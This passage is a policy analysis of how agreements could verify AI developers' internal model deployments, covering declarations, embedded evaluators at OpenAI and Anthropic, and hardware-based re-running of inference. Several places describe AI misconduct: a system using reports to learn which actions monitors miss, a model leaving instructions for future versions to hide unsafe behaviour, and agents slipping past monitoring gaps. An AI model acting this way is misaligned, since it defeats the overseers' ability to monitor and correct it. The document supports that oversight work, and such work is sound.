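Developers can fairly object that internal models change too often for this much paperwork. If engineers fine-tune a model every week, a quarterly declaration would list about thirteen checkpoints. But most entries in the Heron specimen are figures that a company presumably needs anyway to schedule computing jobs and control access, so software could fill in much of the form. The safety argument takes more work, which Delaney and colleagues reduce by letting developers reuse recent evaluations and largely reaffirm an earlier report when the risk has not changed. They also designed one format to satisfy all three legal frameworks.

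A related objection is that fixed schedules require reports even when nothing has happened. Reports triggered by a change in risk would avoid this, but the developer would then decide whether the risk had changed. A quarterly report is a reasonable check on that judgement, and it can be short when nothing has changed.

The more serious objection is that disclosure could expose sensitive information. The purposes entry shows a rival what a company is investing in, and a list of permissions would help a thief or a malicious employee decide which account to target. A misbehaving AI system could also exploit a report by learning which of its actions the monitors usually miss and using that information to avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues want developers to consider this risk when they decide what to redact.

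The usual reply is tiered confidentiality, in which different readers see different amounts of information. California adopted a simple form of it in amendments to SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to the state instead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's proposal for federal law, would have developers publish regular risk reports and a general description of their security, and give the details to a government agency on request.

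An agreement could disclose information in three tiers. The public would learn that a model exists, when its internal use began and how many incidents there had been. Other parties to the agreement would also see the number of agents and the amount of computing, in broad ranges so that they could estimate a lead without learning the research strategy. Only the overseer would see permissions, exact purposes and defences against insiders.

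The drawback of this arrangement is that parties have to trust the overseer with what they cannot see themselves. Companies in one country may accept a regulator in that role, but rival states may find nobody they all trust. The overseer's files would also be an obvious target for spies.

A party could reduce this problem by keeping the most sensitive tier of its declaration private and publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later saw the file could recalculate the code, and even a one-word change would produce a different result. The party could then withhold the file for a year but could not rewrite it undetected after an accusation. The hash would not prevent the original declaration from being false.

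### What a declaration can prove

A declaration commits a party to claims that evidence can contradict. Suppose the company has declared two checkpoints, and an evaluator finds a third, Heron C, in logs from 10 September. The company then has to admit either a false statement or a mistake, whereas without a declaration it could say that it had never claimed to have only two. Because the declaration includes dates and numbers, a single log entry is enough to contradict it. Almost no discovery would contradict a general statement that the company manages its internal risks responsibly.

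Employees could provide some of this evidence. SB 53 protects staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes dealing with critical safety incidents. An engineer who only used Heron C would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amendments also removed contractors from the new protection. According to Morrison Foerster's comparison, the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

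The penalties for a false report are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that the same amendments cut from $10 million. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a hidden model is worth $100 million to its owner, who would lose that gain if caught. If the only other penalty were a $1 million fine, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 100/101, or about 99%, for hiding the model to be unprofitable on average. Restoring the $10 million maximum would lower this only to about 91%. Damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the fine does.

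Both laws also excuse a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This is fair to a company that miscounted its agents, but it gives a dishonest company an incentive to keep poor records. An agreement could reduce that incentive by treating any unlisted checkpoint as a breach, whatever the reason, with a lighter penalty for parties that correct the list before anyone else finds the error.

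Honest declarations are useful even when nobody can verify them. They let parties prepare for a rival's next model, and they may prevent a false alarm over a deployment that everyone would have accepted. Anthropic's proposal nevertheless describes transparency alone as no longer sufficient. Delaney and colleagues reach a similar view about reporting, partly because its value depends on whether regulators can assess the reports they receive.

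A list of models can be accurate in every entry and still omit the most important model, and more detail about Heron would not reveal the omission. Totals help a little, because a party that declares all its computing has to account for every chip-hour, and those used by a hidden model would have to come out of some declared use. But if the company also runs a data centre that it never declared, the figures for Heron will still add up.

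## Evaluators working inside companies: terms of access

A company can safely make a false declaration as long as no outsider can compare it with the company's records. An embedded evaluator could make that comparison, and might notice an undeclared checkpoint such as Heron C in a job log or hear an engineer mention it over lunch. The evaluator's options would then depend on a contract that the company had helped write.

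*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed terms for such contracts. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the paper on 21 September 2026, nine days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in.

### From contract to published finding

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models without working inside the companies that develop them. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before release. These tests show what a model can do, but reveal little about what permissions it has inside the company or who reads the alerts when it misbehaves. They also tend to happen because a release is coming, so outsiders may never test a model that the company uses only internally.

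In an embedded assessment, the company and the evaluators first sign a contract, and the company vets the evaluators and gives them desks and laptops. The evaluators collect evidence and write a private report. After the company corrects factual errors and asks for redactions, the evaluators publish the rest, and the company says which recommendations it will follow. Charnock and colleagues divide the arrangement into seven choices: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation.

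They recommend that evaluators examine at least how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents and whether its models are aligned, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intended. They would like evaluators to go on to check the security of model weights and compliance with any limits on the pace of development, including a waiting period. Evaluators should check the alignment of training checkpoints as well as finished models. While OpenAI was training its o3 model with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may also keep a bad motive but stop writing it down before training ends, so an evaluator who saw only the final version could find nothing wrong.

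Evaluators would gather evidence from computer systems, staff and documents, and check each source against the others. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR found that changing a single setting could remove an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. The paper therefore proposes employee-like access, comparable to that of company staff who do similar risk assessments or of its senior alignment researchers. The company would grant any relevant request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the evaluators.

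Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently, because their findings go out of date as internal models change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this by stationing at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Short visits are also hard to plan. Last summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to investigate the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI for two days but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

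Where permanent evaluators are not yet feasible, the paper suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. It also considers surprise inspections and visits at the company's invitation, though a company might invite evaluators mainly when it expected good news. The theory of inspection games favours surprise inspections, but a company needs time to vet visitors and prepare their laptops. A permanent team would largely avoid this delay, because its members would already be vetted and equipped and could decide each day whose records to examine.

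Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that protect both sides. The company would grant a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue evaluators for testing within the agreed scope. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and keep control of the text of their reports. In return, they would accept confidentiality rules, company-managed laptops and limits on what they could take off site.

The options for disclosure are to publish nothing, only a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let the company block publication of everything except the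 purpose and dates of the review. This clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it should not be in an agreement, because a party would use it when the findings were worst.

Quarterly reports, like quarterly filings, can also delay news of a new model. An evaluator might see the model on its first day of use, but the other parties could wait three months to read about it. Evaluators would need a way to send short notices between reports.

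The paper recommends that evaluators report a serious finding first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remains unresolved. It treats escalation to a government as a later addition, for cases where the company's own governance has failed. Rival developers would not be told directly and would learn of a problem from the public report. This is reasonable for a voluntary contract between a company and an evaluator, but the parties to an agreement would want their shared overseer to be told as well.

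### Claims to test and levels of assurance

Apollo Research, the organisation behind the primer on internal deployment, has organised its assessment of OpenAI around four claims. They concern subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the claims from the announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
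2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

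When an evaluation tests a specific claim, the developer and the evaluator both know what evidence the evaluator needs. Apollo Research needs training data and rewards to judge whether training rewarded subversion, and records of internal use to judge internal behaviour. It has argued more generally that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and that outsiders should either examine training runs themselves or verify developers' accounts of them.

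The drawback of this design is that evaluators test only the claims somebody wrote down. All four claims concern how models behave, so Apollo could find them all true while the company ran another model it had never mentioned. An agreement could add a fifth claim, that the party has declared every model above the size threshold. Evaluators would need some access to company-wide records to test it, because evidence about one model cannot rule out the existence of others.

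*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. A four-month pilot on selected models seems to belong near the lowest level. That may be enough for an honest developer that wants help finding its own mistakes. But a party that hides a model is deceiving the evaluator, so an agreement would need audits near the highest level to address undeclared deployments.

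### The September pledges and earlier practice

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team, whatever its rivals did. As Charnock and colleagues report, he promised the team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

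Evaluators had previously worked on narrower terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote its own conclusions, but each company had to approve the publication of its non-public information. Most of this work was not embedded, but it was closer in one respect to shared oversight than a contract with a single company is, because one evaluator examined four rivals over the same period. METR presumably had to rely on each company to identify its most capable model.

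OpenAI also hosted a pilot review that became public only in October. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

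OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary 72 days after the exercise ended. The company could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The pilot clearly worked as a way to improve OpenAI's monitoring, but a summary with an unknown number of redactions would be much less useful to a rival deciding whether to keep trusting OpenAI.

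### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. The table combines the terms given by ITPro, UA.News and Mowshowitz.

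| Evaluator | Subject | Models and runs covered | Staff, length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, for agreed periods | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed; a further assessment of monitoring is planned | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the run; OpenAI says reports will follow |
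| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Training runs | Researchers embedded at OpenAI; findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some publication |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Tests from the later stages of training | OpenAI says reports will follow |

Apollo's part alone is much larger than the earlier pilots. Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, about 35 times the effort of METR's three weeks at Anthropic and 17 times that of the summer pilot on OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo's two reports also roughly match the frequency GovAI recommends, but one covers training incentives and the other covers tests, internal use and detectability. Because each subject gets only one report, a reader could not tell from it whether things had improved by the following quarter.

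The terms on access to employees fall furthest short of the September pledge. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Evaluators approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not chosen.

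Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold data if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, an Italian news report, adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it regards as essential. These terms improve on the summer pilot, whose evaluators could not disclose the redactions.

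Apollo still thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including to records the developer might prefer to hide. TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist being shut down. Steidley said an outsider would need this kind of access to establish whether a developer had trained a model specifically to do well on such a test.

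Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but judges that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but not the September pledge. On the known terms he is right, since an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would struggle to do most jobs. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the fairer test will be whether the next contracts are broader.

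### A second model outside the contract

Suppose an evaluator with access to the records of one large training run finds that a model called Kestrel graded some of the answers. The company has not declared Kestrel, and the evaluator's contract does not cover it. The evaluator wants to examine Kestrel, publish the discovery and warn the other parties to an agreement.

| Terms | Examine Kestrel? | Publish the discovery? | Tell other parties directly? |
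|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Only if OpenAI extends the agreed list of models | Partly, as a question Apollo could not assess; OpenAI may ask for redactions | No right among the reported terms |
| METR at OpenAI | Not in the first phase, which covers one run | Uncertain; on the summer pilot's terms, OpenAI could have cut it and METR could not have disclosed the cut | No right among the reported terms |
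| Goodfire at OpenAI | Only if OpenAI brings Kestrel into the work | Unlikely, as the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No right among the reported terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Only if the tests under review include Kestrel | Uncertain | No right among the reported terms |
| Anthropic's September pledge | Yes, if the company's own risk staff could | Yes, though the company could redact commercially sensitive details | Only through the public report |
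| GovAI's proposal | Yes, if relevant to the agreed subjects and the company has no specific reason to refuse | Yes, with a note on whether redactions are material | No; the company's safety lead and board come first, and perhaps later a government |

Under Apollo's contract, what Apollo could report about Kestrel depends on how the evaluator learned of it. A log entry is evidence that Apollo could cite, subject to redaction. If an engineer had mentioned Kestrel instead, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof, and it could hardly get proof about a model outside its access. OpenAI could refuse to confirm the statement, but Apollo could then publish the refusal. The clause allowing this is more valuable than it looks, provided that Apollo may say what the statement was about, because any careful rival would be alerted by a refusal to confirm something about OpenAI's internal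 models.

The Anthropic pledge and GovAI's proposal look much better in the table, but both tie the evaluator's access to that of certain employees. If a few executives hid Kestrel from the company's safety staff, as in the power-grab scenario, an evaluator with the same permissions as those staff would not know about it either. Employee-like access therefore works best against mistakes and ordinary concealment, where many people inside the company know the facts.

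The scope of a contract can matter more than the effort evaluators put in. Suppose Kestrel runs 1% of the company's internal jobs, and evaluators draw 300 job records at random from the whole company. The chance that they see Kestrel at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Evaluators have no chance of finding Kestrel if their contract limits them to the records of a run in which it took no part, however many records they read. A company determined to hide Kestrel could keep Kestrel's jobs out of the logs, but it would then have to run them on chips that its other records did not account for.

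An agreement could deal with this case by adding two clauses to every evaluator's contract. The first would let the evaluator draw random records from an index of all internal jobs, with each record showing only the model's name and the amount of computing. The second would require the evaluator to notify the shared overseer if the declaration omitted a model above the threshold. The notice would contain only that fact, so it would reveal almost nothing about the company's research. It would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, if the company trusted the evaluator to keep everything else confidential.

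### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

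The three fired researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the researchers' open letter,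 which says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also agreed with the letter that being able to monitor frontier models is important, and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

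The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the breach was, and the three can describe only what the company told them. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR. The other fear in the letter, that colleagues would now be afraid to speak freely, is harder to allay. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can be part of a case for dismissal, and they do not know what kind of contact is prohibited. OpenAI says that it forgives good-faith mistakes, which may reassure some of them.

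GovAI's proposed safe harbour would protect the evaluator, and the dismissals suggest that employees need similar protection. A contract could give staff a written description of what they may discuss, and the company could promise not to punish anyone for answering an accredited evaluator's questions in good faith. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives the people on it some of this clarity, but it probably makes informal conversations with an evaluator seem riskier to everyone else. Whistleblower programmes are a separate route for employees who want to report a problem without waiting for an evaluator to ask.

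### Secrecy, independence and money

Companies' main objection to wider access is that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, a fear that CNA's report also mentions. Charnock and colleagues propose supervision, vetting and a cooling-off period before an evaluator could join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

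This argument is persuasive for individuals but less so for their organisations. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could pass an idea from one to the other without anybody changing jobs. It could assign each company a separate team and keep the teams from sharing notes, but then nobody could compare the two companies, and that comparison is much of what other parties would want from a common evaluator. A workable compromise might be to let the teams share only their answers to a fixed list of questions about compliance.

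Security partly favours embedding evaluators in companies. Remote testing can expose login credentials over the internet, and developers have less control over an outside tester's computers. OpenAI has described a case in which its testing partner Irregular misconfigured an environment that should have been isolated, letting models reach the public internet. Testing on site avoids such weaknesses at the tester's end, although OpenAI's own test environment failed to contain its models in July.

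Critics understate the companies' case against giving evaluators access to Slack. Internal channels mix safety discussions with personal matters and business strategy, and staff who knew that outsiders were reading might move sensitive conversations elsewhere. These concerns justify limiting access, but hardly justify refusing it altogether. A company could give evaluators access to the channels used for safety and incidents, and let them request searches of other channels for the name of a model or an event.

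Developers might also fear that a court would order them to hand over an evaluator's notes, as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that, while assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that invite scrutiny bear this risk. An agreement that required every party to host evaluators would remove that disadvantage.

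Independence is harder to secure by contract. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and no payments that depend on the result. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. This dependence matters because analysing a single incident can use several hundred thousand dollars' worth of model time.

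Goodfire's position is the most awkward of the four. Mowshowitz cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, and Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer. But a rival would be unwise to treat a review written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers as evidence that OpenAI was keeping an agreement.

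Even an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer has a reason to soften its criticism if the developer chooses its evaluators and decides whether to invite them back. The parties to an agreement could weaken that incentive by paying into a common fund and letting the overseer assign evaluators to companies. They could also rotate the teams, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Few organisations are qualified, so for some years the overseer would probably choose from much the same ones as OpenAI did.

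## Checking what declared data centres are running

An evaluator who samples job records at random still depends on the company to have recorded every job honestly. Workload verification checks whether a data centre runs the computations its operator says it runs, using evidence from the hardware as well as the company's records. In the Heron example, it could help establish whether the declared 2.1 million chip-hours went to the two declared checkpoints.

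*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks verification into four questions:

1. Did the operator run the declared jobs as described?
2. Do those jobs comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also run anything undeclared?
4. Does the party have other chips that it never declared?

The fourth question requires a search outside the declared sites. A party that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so excellent checks on any three questions cannot make up for a poor check on the remaining one.

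### How a check works

Suppose the checkpoint Heron A writes some code for an engineer on 20 August. The operator saves a record of the job, including the model version, input, output, settings and chips used. The full record contains company secrets, so the operator gives the overseer only a cryptographic hash of it. After that, the operator cannot change the record unnoticed.

A separate device, or a feature of the chips, keeps a second record that the operator cannot edit. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash and timestamp all traffic in both directions, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Other devices could copy the data sent between chips or measure the chips' power use.

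The overseer waits until it has the hashes before picking some jobs at random, so the operator cannot limit its honest records to the jobs it expects the overseer to check. The operator sends the full records for those jobs and the model to a trusted facility that both sides have inspected. The facility checks that each record matches its hash, then reruns the jobs.

If Heron A wrote the code, the second run should produce nearly the same output. If an undeclared model such as Kestrel wrote it, Heron A will probably produce something else, and the overseer will have found a false record. The overseer also compares the declared total computing with the readings from the independent devices.

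Checking inference takes less computing than the original job. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but the facility already has the whole output and can process all its tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times faster than generating them. At that speed, the facility could check 1% of the output of Heron's 1,500 chips with three to five similar chips.

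### How many records to check

If a share f of the records is false and the overseer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

As in the Kestrel example, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false record when f = 1%. That chance is about the same for 3 billion jobs as for 30,000. But the overseer needs many more checks when false records are rarer.

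| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Jobs also differ greatly in size, so an overseer should sample chip-hours at random instead of jobs. Suppose an operator falsifies one of its 10,000 job records, but that job used 5% of the computing. A random sample of 300 jobs has a 3% chance of including it. If the overseer instead picks random chip-hours and checks the job running in each, every pick has a 5% chance of landing on the false record, and 59 picks give a 95% chance of finding it.

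The formula assumes that a second run always exposes a false record and never flags an honest one. If reruns expose only half of the false records, 300 checks at f = 1% have a 78% chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95%. If reruns wrongly flag one honest record in 100, the same 300 checks produce about three false alarms, so the overseer should look at more evidence before accusing anyone.

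The most important assumption is that every computation has a record. If the operator keeps Kestrel out of the logs, the overseer could check every record without finding it. Sampling must therefore be combined with what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which the overseer estimates the chips' total work and looks for work missing from the records.

### Chip features, monitoring devices and trusted data centres

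Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could address all four questions by itself, so parties could combine several in case one fails.

| Layer | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed logs of what they run | Parties may not trust the supplier, and attackers may break the features |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
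| Analog sensors | Meters help estimate total computing, while a trusted facility re-runs samples | Small deployments can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may reveal a violation | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other party's help | Third parties can rarely check the evidence |

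The first layer relies on two chip features, secure boot and Confidential Computing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log every job and sign the log with a key that the operator cannot read. Confidential Computing lets several parties feed encrypted data into a program they have agreed on, without seeing one another's data. The chip signs the result to confirm that the program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy technology group OpenMined.

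Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break the current versions of these protected environments. A state may also suspect a rival's chip maker of building in a backdoor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the environments suit checks on a single chip better than checks on a full frontier training run, until cluster-wide versions are ready for production.

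Separate monitoring devices reduce the need to trust the chips. Parties could add some of them to existing data centres, and a device with one simple function should be easier for both sides to inspect than an AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, outlines a scheme that combines such devices with a mutually verified data centre. The devices would collect evidence at each party's sites, and the shared centre would run tests without exposing the underlying data.

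The main purpose of the shared centre is to ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. It could take in large amounts of confidential data and release only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". If it worked, it would come close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal case, in which inspectors learn only whether a state is complying. However, it would need copies of the models it checked, so it would attract spies, as the overseer's files would.

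Operators and overseers may also disagree about whether the operator should read the tests beforehand. The operator wants to check that they won't extract its secrets, but knowing the tests would make it easier to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could instead agree on a program that limits what the tests can access and how much information they can output, so that the operator could accept tests it had not read.

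### Why internal use is harder to check than a training run

A large training run occupies thousands of closely connected chips for months. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that limiting the connections between groups of chips can rule out such a run, because the groups would have to exchange more data than the connections could carry. They think this may be one of the most effective methods if states need verification soon, since it uses existing technology and requires little access. But each group could still run inference, so the method would not prevent an undeclared internal deployment.

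Internal use of a finished model is inference, so a chip running the company's own research agents does much the same calculations as one serving customers. The company can also spread the internal work over many small groups of chips. If both kinds of work run in one building, a meter on the building's power supply measures only their combined use.

Internal deployments can also be small. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, and Heron, with 1,500 chips over 59 days, would probably fall below that scale. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes are unlikely to work reliably for small deployments, because so few people need to know about them. Chip features and network taps might still work, but both need much more development.

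Some rules, such as a waiting period, forbid work because of its purpose. A permitted job and a forbidden one can use the same model on the same chips for the same length of time, so hardware readings cannot distinguish them. The table shows which declared facts hardware could establish.

| Declared fact | What hardware evidence could establish | What needs logs or people |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Whether the declared checkpoint produced the sampled outputs | How staff developed the checkpoint and what they call it |
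| Time | When the recorded jobs ran | Whether an earlier, unrecorded use took place |
| Site | Which identified chips did the work | Who was directing it from elsewhere |
| Volume | Roughly how much computing the chips did | How many agents or employees shared it |
| Permissions | Very little | Access settings and an evaluator's own tests |
| Purpose | Very little | Job descriptions, the resulting code and interviews |

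### Experiments on re-running inference

Running the same model twice on the same input often gives different outputs, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Even without that randomness, rounding errors depend on the order in which chips do the arithmetic, which changes with the server's load. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on one input, with random choice turned off, produced 80 different outputs. An operator with a false record could blame this variation when a rerun doesn't match the record.

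Karvonen and colleagues solve most of the problem by having both sides use the same random numbers. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T (the temperature, which controls how random the output is), and chooses the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

If both sides start from the same seed, a number that determines all the later random numbers, they get the same gᵢ. Only rounding can then change the result when the same model is rerun with the same settings, and over 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token differs, the checker calculates how far the total for the operator's token fell below the highest total. A tiny gap suggests rounding, while a series of large gaps suggests that the operator used a different model or different settings.

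The experiments tested whether this method could detect a model that the operator had compressed to 4-bit precision, which makes it cheaper to run but slightly changes its outputs. With 300 tokens, the method separated the compressed model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The method required no extra computation from the operator, although the checker had to run the model. This is encouraging for agreements, because a different model would probably change the outputs more than compression does. However, two checkpoints only a week apart might be much harder to tell apart, and a waiting period could depend on doing so.

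A second version of the method needs only two tokens, because the operator also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. But such fingerprints show only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. To find out which model wrote the text, an overseer also needs the shared seed.

Differences between chips made the comparison less reliable. When the researchers pooled honest results from two generations of Nvidia chips, A100 and H200, a small change in the sampling temperature of a 30-billion-parameter model became harder to detect. A trusted facility should therefore use the same kinds of chips as the operators it checks, and would have to buy new ones when those operators upgrade.

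*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in a design closer to a complete monitoring system. A separate trusted server re-runs inference to detect whether an attacker is hiding stolen model weights in ordinary answers. In tests on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the method cut the amount of information an attacker could hide by a factor of at least 200 for one of the largest models. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a server with a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in its abstract but as 10⁻²% in its introduction, a hundredfold difference that would matter greatly to an overseer checking millions of answers.

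An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers, and developers have their own reasons to want this technology. It protects their weights and can reveal faults in their systems, such as one that degraded Anthropic's models for weeks before anyone noticed. If a developer had already installed such a server for security, accepting one for an agreement would be cheaper, but the overseer would need assurance that the developer did not control the server.

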